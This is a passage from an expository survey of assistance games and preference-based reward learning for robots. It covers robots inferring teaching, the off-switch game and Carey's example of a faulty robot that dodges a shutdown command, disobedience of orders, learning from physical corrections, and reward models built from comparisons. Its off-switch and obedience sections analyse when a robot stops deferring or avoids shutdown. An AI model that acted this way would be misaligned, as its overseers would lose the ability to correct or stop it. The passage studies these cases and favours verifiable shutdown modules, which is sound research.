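| The robot expects a lone expert | 80% | 80% |

The robot that expects a lone expert always builds the tall shape, which suits 80% of people. The robot that expects teaching satisfies everyone who teaches. But lone experts who want the tall shape put a block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the low shape, disappointing 40% of all lone experts. With this prior, the robot that expects teaching satisfies more people overall only if more than half of them teach.

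Milli and Dragan proved that the order is the same in every game with a shared reward, so a robot that misses someone's teaching scores at least as well as one that imagines teaching where there is none. The robot that expects a lone expert is, by definition, the best partner for one, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with a lone expert. A teacher does at least as well as a lone expert would with the robot that expects a lone expert, provided that teaching helps at all. Although missing teaching gives the higher final score, it can still lose more compared with the right assumption. If 30% of people wanted the low shape and the robot knew it, missing teaching would satisfy 70% of people instead of 100%, while imagining it would satisfy 65% instead of 70%.

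They also tested this on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, who moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose them points, which gives eight possible rewards. Some participants knew that a learner would watch their path and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. As the theory predicts, a robot that expected teaching from people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than a robot that expected lone experts but was paired with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected lone experts did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, although the difference was within the margin of error.

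One reason is that people asked to teach don't always do it the way the model predicts. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the lone-expert model did. In simulation, a similar mix of people lowered the accuracy to 90% for the robot that expected teaching, but it was still more accurate than the robot that didn't, so people must also depart from the model in other ways.

Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions more accurately made no difference, and Milli and Dragan show that it can even do harm. A model may predict well because it gets the common, unambiguous actions right, but the robot's inference depends on what the model implies about the ambiguous ones.

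Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the result, even if its model of the person is wrong. The block example supports them when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose half of people want the low shape but the robot's prior is still 0.2. The robot that expects a lone expert still builds the tall shape and satisfies 50% of people, while the robot that expects teaching satisfies 75%, even if nobody teaches. Milli and Dragan's ranking does not cover this case, because a robot with the wrong prior is no longer the best partner for a lone expert.

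People can also learn from a bad result. Someone who wanted the tall shape and got the low one can put the block on top next time. With the other robot, no move would help someone who wants the low shape. This is a good reason to expect teaching when the robot's prior is unreliable and people work with it repeatedly. But Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only on simulated players, so this doesn't rebut the evidence from real demonstrations. A designer with a well-measured prior and users who see the robot once would probably do better to assume lone experts.

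### Learning a code together

If people and robots meet repeatedly, they might work out what each action means as they go. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In each of T rounds, the person has a goal, which may change from round to round, and takes one action. The robot sees the action, responds, and finds out how much reward the two earned.

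Even finding a good code is a large computation. With 10 goals, 5 actions for the person and 5 for the robot, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first algorithms that provably learn in a reasonable time, with the guarantee

total reward ≥ (1 − 1/e) · (total of the best fixed pair) − shortfall

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 63%. The shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. If the person and the robot agree beforehand on how a sequence of the person's actions will encode a new policy for the robot, the shortfall grows only as about √T. Ignoring constants, that is 100 instead of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds.

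No fast algorithm can guarantee a better factor than 63% in every game, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This limit already applies to games where the person's actions serve only as signals. Suppose an owner has three gestures and the robot has twenty routines, each of which suits some of the owner's goals. They have to assign one routine to each gesture so that the three routines together suit as many goals as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that, if the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best answer.

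The guarantee requires the person to change their code rarely and the robot to adapt quickly when they do. The robot's part is fairly simple, because it runs a separate learner for each action the person might take and needs to know only its own options and the reward. In a house, though, somebody would have to report that reward after every round. The person's part is more demanding, because they have to follow an algorithm that works out a joint plan from all their past goals. The proof does not cover an owner who acts out of habit. It also allows only one exchange per goal, so it leaves out tasks like the coffee delivery, in which the owner can watch the arm and step in several times before the cup arrives.

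## When does a cooperative robot misread the person or stop deferring?

An owner watching the coffee delivery can stop the arm at any moment, provided the robot lets them. A robot designed for an assistance game defers when it expects a better result from deferring, not because a separate rule requires it. Its expectation depends on what it assumes about the person.

### A robot that can refuse to be switched off

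Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. The robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows U, either allows the action or switches the robot off.

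Suppose a robot could clear a half-full cup from a desk. With probability 0.6 the owner has finished with it, and clearing it is worth +2. With probability 0.4 the owner is still drinking, and clearing it is worth −1.

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 on average.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, if the owner never makes a mistake.

The robot gains 0.4 by waiting, which is the average loss that the owner's veto prevents. In general, the gain over the better of the other two options is

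Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

The robot's gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains a little by waiting.

The result holds only if the veto carries information about whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would yield only 0.4, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and act.

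### When the owner makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability p, whichever answer is right. Waiting then yields

1.2(1 − p) − 0.4p = 1.2 − 1.6p

This falls below 0.8 once p exceeds 0.25, and from then on the robot should act without asking. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes:

| Robot's probability that the owner has finished | Acting | Waiting for an owner who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops asking |
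|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.5% |

A robot that is completely certain has no reason to wait for anyone who ever errs.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the noisy-rational model includes this effect. With β = 1, the owner wrongly stops a good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows a bad one 27% of the time. Waiting for the owner's decision is then worth 0.95, so the robot still asks. With β = 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.73, so the robot acts without asking.

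People would sometimes want a robot to stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants just to keep it deferential. In their simulations, this made the robot less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

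### Orders that the robot cannot explain

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the analysis from one veto to a series of orders. Their robot uses each order as evidence about the person's reward weights θ, then takes the action that looks best under its estimate, even if the person ordered a different one. They proved that the best such robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the best order. When the person is fallible, this robot gains more reward than a blindly obedient one, and it eventually follows only the best orders.

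Some disobedience is easy to defend. In an example from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity, and the robot can refuse and offer to fetch a dolly instead.

But the proof assumes that the robot's features include everything the person cares about. Suppose the robot with the coffee cup scores routes only by length, and the owner orders the short detour of 1.3 metres. A negative weight on length favours the straight line of 1.0 metres, and a positive weight favours the long detour of 2.0 metres. No weight makes the short detour the single best route, so the robot will not take it, however often the owner repeats the order.

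Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots with extra features were more obedient than necessary at first, but still learned to do as well as possible. A designer unsure whether to include a feature should therefore include it.

They also proposed a way for the robot to detect that it is missing features. It uses the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, the weights that best explain the orders without any prior beliefs. A robot using this estimate follows a first order whenever some set of weights would justify it. So the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have followed each one had it seen no others. The owner's order for the short detour would fail this check every time. If the robot would often have disobeyed,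 its features are probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this test helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others.

### When the fault lies in the robot's own code

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such a test is reliable only if the rest of the robot works correctly. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the test, but then carries out the bad action every time, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

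In Carey's main example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It can only learn from an order to stop which of the two cases it is in, and it has no reason to stop in either case.

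The faulty robot meets the −50 case in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The other 95% can add at most 1.45 to the average, so the person would be better off without the robot. The off-switch theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct.

If engineers hard-code a shutdown command, the average rises to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it starts on the risky one. However, a faulty robot that can reach the risky outcome by a route on which the command is unavailable will take that route. Paying the robot to shut down does not reliably solve this:

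- With a large payment, even a working robot shuts down whenever it can.
- With a payment equal to what the robot expects to earn by continuing, it leaves the button alone if avoiding it costs a little, but avoids it if that brings a small benefit.

Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the robot is wrong. The robot should also have a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so the proposal doesn't require abandoning that framework. For a robot arm on a table, the module is fairly easy to build, because a switch that cuts power to the motors works whatever the software has calculated.

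### When each side knows something the other does not

A robot can have a reason not to ask even if its code is correct and the person never errs. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with a software assistant that deletes files. The assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type, and the person knows which version of the operating system is running. The four combinations are equally likely, and these are the values of running the code:

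| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can go only by the version. The person allows the code on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average, and refuses it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1, so the overall average is 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A robot arm is in a similar position when it can sense that a cup is empty but its owner cannot see inside.

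Always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything the robot knows, and the robot never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the robot ask less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the best plan is to run one type of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 4/3.

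This happens partly because a request carries information. If the robot asks only about one type of code, the person learns from the request which type it is. If the robot can report everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again. But letting it send only a few more messages can make it defer less.

These results also assume that asking does not reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original off-switch result needs this assumption too. In the example of the cup on the desk, the robot would stop asking an owner who never errs if each interruption reduced the payoff by more than 0.4.

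Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise the person's payoff can still be a concern, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what the person wants. This answers a possible defence of assistance games, that the robot does nothing wrong because the best plan by definition gives the person the highest payoff. They do not know how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

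Another defence is for the robot to read people's moves as teaching, which makes it easier for them to correct, as in Lazarski and Fisac's block-building example. This helps when the true goal is among those the robot considers, but it doesn't fix a wrong sign or a missing feature. Milli and colleagues offer advice that covers more of these cases. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable, and in the long run decide intelligently when to obey.

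### Learning from a push

Owners of robot arms can also correct them by hand. A conventional arm yields to a push and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the plan itself was wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. The robot plans the best path τᴿ under its current weights θ̂ and follows it gently enough for a person to push it aside.
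2. When someone pushes, the robot bends the rest of the path smoothly in that direction. It takes the result, τᴴ, as the path the person wants.
3. It compares the feature totals of the two paths and updates its weights.
4. It plans a new path and carries on with the task.

The update is

θ̂_new = θ̂ + α[Φ(τᴴ) − Φ(τᴿ)]

where α sets how much one push counts. The rule follows from the noisy-rational model, with a penalty for the person's effort and a prior that keeps the weights near their starting values. To react in real time, the robot keeps only its single best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible value. It also never acts just to find out more about what the person wants.

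This example uses the usual table, with invented numbers for the push and α = 3. The robot starts with a weight of −1 on path length and 0 on distance travelled over the laptop, so it plans the straight line, which passes over the laptop for 0.4 metres. A push bends this into a path 1.1 metres long that passes over the laptop for only 0.1 metres. The push has added 0.1 metres to the length and cut the distance over the laptop by 0.3 metres. Multiplying these changes by α and adding them to the old weights gives −0.7 and −0.9. The straight line now scores −1.06 and the short detour −0.91, so the robot takes the detour.

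The weight on length has also changed, although the owner did not mean that short paths matter less. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To prevent it, they update only the one feature the person was most likely trying to correct. In the example, the weights would then be −1 and −0.9, and the robot would still take the detour.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original rule with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The participants had to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry it lower, or keep it away from a laptop. The learning arm needed significantly less force and less time in contact with the person than an arm that returned to its old path, and it came closer to the desired behaviour. Participants rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other arm, but they did not find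 it more predictable.

The researchers made the robot's inference easier than it would be in a home. They chose the goal themselves and showed participants the desired path beforehand. The robot had only two features to consider, its speed and the feature that needed correcting.

### When nearness to the laptop is not on the list

Suppose the robot's only feature is path length, with none for the laptop. The same push changes the weight on length from −1 to −0.7. The straight line is still the best path, so the arm heads back over the laptop. After four such pushes the weight is +0.2, and the longest route the robot can find scores highest.

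Giving the robot more features can make its mistakes more plausible. Suppose it also measures its distance from the owner, and the push happens to move the cup away from the owner's chair. The robot may then learn to keep away from the owner. This would look like success until somebody moved the laptop to the far side of the table. The robot would then swerve over the laptop to keep its distance from the owner.

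One warning sign that the robot is misreading a person is that they appear to act almost at random. Suppose the owner always takes the short detour, and the robot estimates β from this using only route length, with a fixed weight of −1. The best fit is β ≈ 0.85, which gives the short detour a probability of only 35%, barely higher than if the owner chose among the three routes at random. If the robot adds the laptop feature with a weight of −2, a high β can fit the same behaviour almost perfectly.

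Bobu and colleagues (2020) use this kind of signal. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes their method as estimating β together with the reward weights to measure how badly the robot's set of possible objectives fits. A low β does not reveal which feature is missing and could also come from a clumsy person, but it gives the robot a reason to distrust its own conclusions. Lazarski and Fisac note that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it saw an action that was unlikely under all its candidate goals.

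### A robot that says what it is unsure about

Merker and colleagues deal with a related problem, in which the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations neglect it. A person who is concentrating on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at all sorts of distances. The robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were just not attending to it. To represent this, the researchers give each feature i its own consistency βᵢ:

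P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(τ))

If βᵢ is zero, the weight θᵢ has no effect on what the person does, so the demonstrations contain no information about it.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Since some features naturally vary more than others, it compares each feature's variation with that in simulated demonstrations, where the demonstrator either did or did not attend to the feature. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. It learns about that feature from the new demonstrations and relies on the old ones for the rest.

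In simulation, the method generally needed fewer extra demonstrations to learn the right reward than asking about random features did. Twelve people then guided a physical arm by hand. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot carry out what it had learned so far, or heard which feature it was unsure about. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's chosen paths, as a share of the range of rewards across all test paths.

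| What people received beforehand | Average change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −1.8% |
| A run by the robot | −1.6% |
| An explanation naming the feature | +2.1% |

The gain was small and depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When it gave old and new demonstrations equal weight for every feature, the explanation condition also made things worse, by 1.7%. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation seems to help mainly because it indicates what the person was attending to, which justifies the weighting. People who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem.

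Explanations did not reduce the workload participants reported. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One participant who liked watching said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path.

The explanation in this study always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations. The robot also can't ask about a feature that is missing from its list. Merker and colleagues suggest that language models can help by proposing features from a description of the task. A language model may well propose "distance to the laptop", but it is less likely to propose something that only this owner cares about.

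Robots can also tell people what they have already learned. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, consider a household where several people teach the same robot at different times, so each has an outdated idea of what it knows. Their learner shows the current teacher two behaviours, ranked by its estimate of what people prefer, and chooses the pair that best corrects that teacher's idea of what it has learned. In a study with 101 people who took turns with a simulated second teacher, the learner got closer to the true reward with these statements than with no statements or a plain summary of its estimates. Some of that gain came from the simulated teacher's turns, and the tailored statements were no better than the summary when only the participants' teaching was counted.

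## How do comparisons between behaviours become a reward function?

In reward modelling, people rank pairs of behaviours, whereas in Mirenzi and Admoni's study the robot ranked them for its teachers. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every step, but an owner who picks the better of two coffee deliveries has only compared two whole attempts.

### Turning choices into scores

The standard method works in a loop:

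1. The current policy attempts the task many times, and the system cuts short clips from the recordings. (The first policy may act at random or come from demonstrations.)
2. A person watches the clips in pairs and picks the better one each time.
3. The system trains a neural network, the reward model r̂, to give higher totals to the clips that people picked.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the policy, using r̂ as the reward.
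5. The improved policy produces new clips, and the process returns to step 2.

The loop is needed because a better policy does things the earlier clips didn't show. Until someone judges this new behaviour, the reward model's scores for it are guesses.

Step 3 requires a formula that connects scores to choices. Most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. *B-Pref* (2021) gives the version for reinforcement learning. If R̂(τ) is the sum of the predicted rewards along a clip τ, then

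P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp R̂(τ₁) / [exp R̂(τ₁) + exp R̂(τ₂)]

This is the noisy-rational rule from the section on inverse reinforcement learning, applied to two options. With totals of 2 and 1, the probability of choosing the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73%. Totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference between the totals matters. Totals of 4 and 2 give 88%.

Training adjusts the network to make the following sum small over all the pairs that people have judged:

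L = −Σ log P(the clip they picked is preferred to the other)

Suppose the network gives two clips totals of 2 and 1, which means a probability of 0.73 that the person picks the first and 0.27 that they pick the second. The pair adds 0.31 to the sum if they pick the first and 1.31 if they pick the second. Each training step changes the difference between the totals in proportion to the probability of the clip they didn't pick, so less probable choices change the reward model more.

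We can't tell from choices between equally long clips whether a constant should be added to the reward of every step, since this raises both clips' totals by the same amount. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that the constant can reverse what the robot should do. If the reward is −1 for each step until the robot reaches its goal, the robot should hurry, but adding 2 makes each step worth +1, so it should never arrive, even though both rewards predict the same choices. Researchers often avoid the problem by making every run last equally long, whatever the robot does.

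### The backflip

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this method work with deep neural networks. People compared clips one or two seconds long. With about 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots learned to run, hop and balance nearly as well as robots that received the true reward. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

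They changed the Bradley-Terry formula slightly to allow for mistakes. If one clip's total is 10 higher than the other's, the plain formula gives the lower-scoring clip about a 0.005% chance of being preferred, so a single careless answer would distort the scores badly. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the probability of either answer at 5% or more.

To choose which pairs to show, they trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. The method was rough, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

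### Asking a useful question

*Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) chose questions more systematically. It used simulated driving and wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, which let the computer keep a probability for every set of weights. The computer generated two new trajectories for a person to compare, rather than picking from existing recordings, and designed them so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

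The coffee routes show how much the choice of question matters. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the owner cares only about path length and that they also give distance above the laptop a weight of −2. With β = 5, as before, the three possible questions compare as follows:

| Question | Chance of picking the first route if only length matters | Chance if the laptop matters too | Expected information |
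|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour or straight line? | 18% | 92% | 0.46 bits |
| Long detour or straight line? | 1% | 27% | 0.13 bits |
| Short detour or long detour? | 97% | 97% | 0 bits |

The robot learns nothing from the last question because it can already predict the answer. If it asks the first question and the owner picks the short detour, its belief that the laptop matters rises from 50% to 84%.

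The table measures information rather than the amount ruled out because the latter can favour showing a person two identical trajectories, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions*. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each answer then has a probability of 50% whatever the person wants, so either answer seems to rule out half of the possibilities when in fact it rules out none. Choosing questions by expected information avoids this and also favours questions that people find easy to answer.

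### Choosing a gait by feel

People can also compare behaviours they have felt. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2020), a person wears an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves their legs. The wearer walks with one gait, then another, and says which was better. They can also suggest a change, such as longer steps. An algorithm called CoSpar estimates how much the wearer would like each gait and decides which to try next. In trials on the physical exoskeleton, it consistently found settings the wearers preferred.

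Comparisons suit this task because few people could rate the comfort of an unfamiliar gait on a numerical scale, and a camera would not capture it. But each answer requires a walk, so hundreds of comparisons would be impractical. CoSpar can work with few comparisons because it adjusts only a few settings, such as step length. It searches these settings directly, without training a neural network policy by reinforcement learning.

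### Judging the result or the decision

Most researchers who use the Bradley-Terry formula assume that people compare the reward collected within each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead tend to judge how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward by the end of its clip, but most viewers would probably prefer what it did.

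They measure the quality of decisions by **regret**, which is how much a clip reduces the reward the robot could have collected. When chance plays no part,

regret(τ) = V*(start) − [R(τ) + V*(end)]

where V*(s) is the most reward that the robot can still collect from state s. A clip has zero regret if every action in it was the best available. To predict choices, they put negative regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the total reward.

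Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step it takes until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. But in the second clip the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so the regret is 4. The regret formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

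When luck is involved, the two readings can turn the same answer into different rewards. Suppose the robot takes a careful detour around the laptop but spills the coffee because somebody bumps the table. Another time, it carries the coffee straight over the laptop and happens not to spill any. The owner prefers the first attempt. If the robot takes this as a judgement of the results, it learns that spills are not so bad, but if it takes it as a judgement of the decisions, it learns that carrying coffee over laptops is a mistake.

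Judgements of results can also leave out what the robot needs to know. Knox and colleagues describe a gamble that wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability, while playing safe brings 0. Someone who always picks the better result will prefer a win to playing safe, and playing safe to a loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth 11, and no number of such answers would reveal whether it is. Someone who judges decisions would prefer even a losing gamble to playing safe if the win is worth 11, and playing safe even to a winning gamble if it is worth 9.

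To test which formula better fits real people's choices, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a simple delivery game and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The regret formula predicted the choices modestly better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. It assigned an average probability of about 57% to the choices people made, while the summed-reward formula assigned about 54%. When the researchers trained policies on small sets of choices, the regret formula led to near-perfect play more often, but with large sets both formulas always led to near-perfect play.

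The volunteers knew the rules and the scoring, and the researchers excluded those who seemed not to understand the game. But someone watching an unfamiliar robot may not know which action was best. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge either results or decisions, depending on their instructions, so a designer could tell the owner which to judge and use the matching formula.

Many systems still interpret real people's choices as if they were based on summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what such a system learns if people actually judge by regret. The system learns each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, note that maximising the advantage still gives the best policy, so this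 mistake may do little harm on the robot that people watched. But an advantage already includes an action's likely consequences on that robot, so if the owner buys a steadier arm, the learned scores will still reflect how often the old arm spilled.

### Whose preferences count?

A reward model usually combines the answers of many people. Suppose careful owners rank the short detour first, the long detour second and the straight line last, while hurried owners rank the routes from shortest to longest. If both groups contribute the same number of comparisons for each pair of routes, a single reward model will put the short detour first, the straight line second and the long detour last, which is neither group's ranking.

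Lin and Brown prove that the model's ranking can match one group's exactly once that group supplies a large enough share of the data. In this example the threshold is two thirds, so if 70% of the comparisons come from careful owners, the model ranks all three routes as they do. People who answer more questions also have more influence on the model. When Lin and Brown let one group in a simulated running task supply ten times as many comparisons as the others, the model gave higher scores to behaviour that suited this group than to behaviour that suited the rest.

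Averaging preserves a preference that everyone shares if it is strong enough. The same paper proves that a single reward model will score every safe run above every unsafe one if everyone's penalty for unsafe behaviour is more than twice the largest total that personal tastes could add to a run. A rule against pouring coffee onto a keyboard would probably meet this condition, but a rule against passing over the laptop would not, because the hurried owners accept that risk.

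One alternative is to learn a separate reward for each person, but each person gives only a few answers, and some of those are mistakes. Separate policies also take a lot of work to check. Kim, Lee and colleagues (July 2026) point out in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that US regulators treat powered medical exoskeletons for the legs as prescription devices that require software validation and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer could hardly validate and clinically evaluate a separate policy for every customer.

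They propose a middle way, called PREC, in which the manufacturer decides how many policies it can check, and the system sorts users into that many groups. It collects labels of "good" or "bad" for single clips instead of comparisons. The system then alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels.
2. It retrains each group's reward model, mainly on its own members' labels and with a small weight on everyone else's. The small weight keeps a group with few members from overfitting.

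For example, suppose a user has labelled five clips. One group's reward model gives each of those labels a probability of 80%, and another's gives each 50%. The probability of all five labels is then 33% under the first model and 3% under the second. If the groups were equally likely beforehand, the user has a 91% probability of belonging to the first.

In simulated walking and running tasks with few and noisy labels, PREC served the whole population better, on three measures, than either one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. Kim and colleagues did not test it on an exoskeleton. The method also leaves the manufacturer with an ethical choice about how many groups to use, which depends partly on what it costs to check them. With three groups, for example, someone whose wishes match none of them gets the policy of the nearest group.

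### Adding a reason

A comparison does not show why the person preferred one behaviour. An owner who picks the short detour may like its distance from the laptop, or may just think the arm moved more smoothly. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Nayak, Shaik and colleagues also asked people for their reasons. People could tick several tags from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness".

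The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the tags. The two predictions share the network's early layers, so training on the tags makes those layers more likely to represent features such as clearance. It does not directly force the reward to depend on those features.

Nayak and colleagues collected 350 answers about a simulated vehicle that drives to a goal around obstacles. They added the learned reward to an ordinary task reward and trained policies on the total. They also tested a simpler change, a penalty that discourages the reward model from giving very large scores or scores that jump from one step to the next. Three people then compared the resulting runs without knowing which policy had produced them. These are the results with the higher of two weights on the learned reward:

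| What the reward model learned from | Runs that reached the goal | How often people preferred its runs |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and tags | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with the penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and tags, with the penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The tags made people like the runs much more, but the penalty had at least as large an effect and required nothing extra from people. With the lower weight, combining the two gave the highest success rate, 78.3%, but the penalty alone reached 75.0%. So the experiment doesn't show that tags add much once the reward model is reasonably smooth. They may matter more when the scene changes, since a tag such as "kept away from the laptop" would help the robot if the laptop moved, provided somebody had put that tag on the list.

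### One reward model for many tasks

The methods described so far need new answers from people for each task. In 2026, several groups released general reward models that score a video of any robot, given the instruction. Most replace people's comparisons with labels that are easier to obtain in bulk.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on scores. It watches a whole attempt and rates the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They chose this scale because, in simulated tests, robots learned almost as fast from a learned progress score as from the simulator's true reward, but more slowly from a learned judgement of success or failure.

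The main difficulty was a lack of failures to learn from. The Open X-Embodiment recordings, which supplied much of the data, are demonstrations, and almost all of them are successful. Lee and colleagues turned some into failures by changing the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Other AI models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. The researchers added attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score how far each one gets. This gave 45,072 scored examples for training.

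On 2,831 further examples, whose scores a person had checked, the larger of the two RoboReward models was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. Google had trained the Gemini model for robotics, while GPT-5 mini is a general model. Both date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for newer models. Without the made-up failures, the smaller RoboReward model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. Accuracy also varied between robots, and on one two-armed robot the larger model was off by 1.39 points.

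Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a physical robot arm. A policy that had learned from demonstrations practised two new tasks, with rewards from RoboReward, Gemini or a person who marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
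| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot clearly learned something from RoboReward's rewards, but it did better on both tasks with the person's rewards. On the monkey task, it succeeded 15 times with the person's rewards and 10 times with RoboReward's. With so few trials, the size of the gap is uncertain.

### What comparisons add to progress labels

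*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons as well as progress labels. Its model estimates the progress in each frame, from 0 to 1, and the chance that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one does the task better. It was trained on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot.

In a successful demonstration, each frame's progress label is the fraction of the time that has elapsed, so a frame a quarter of the way through gets 0.25. This doesn't work for failures, because a robot that drops a marker halfway through has not made steady progress. But a successful attempt can still be ranked above a failed one. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that rankings are usually easier to supply than accurate scores.

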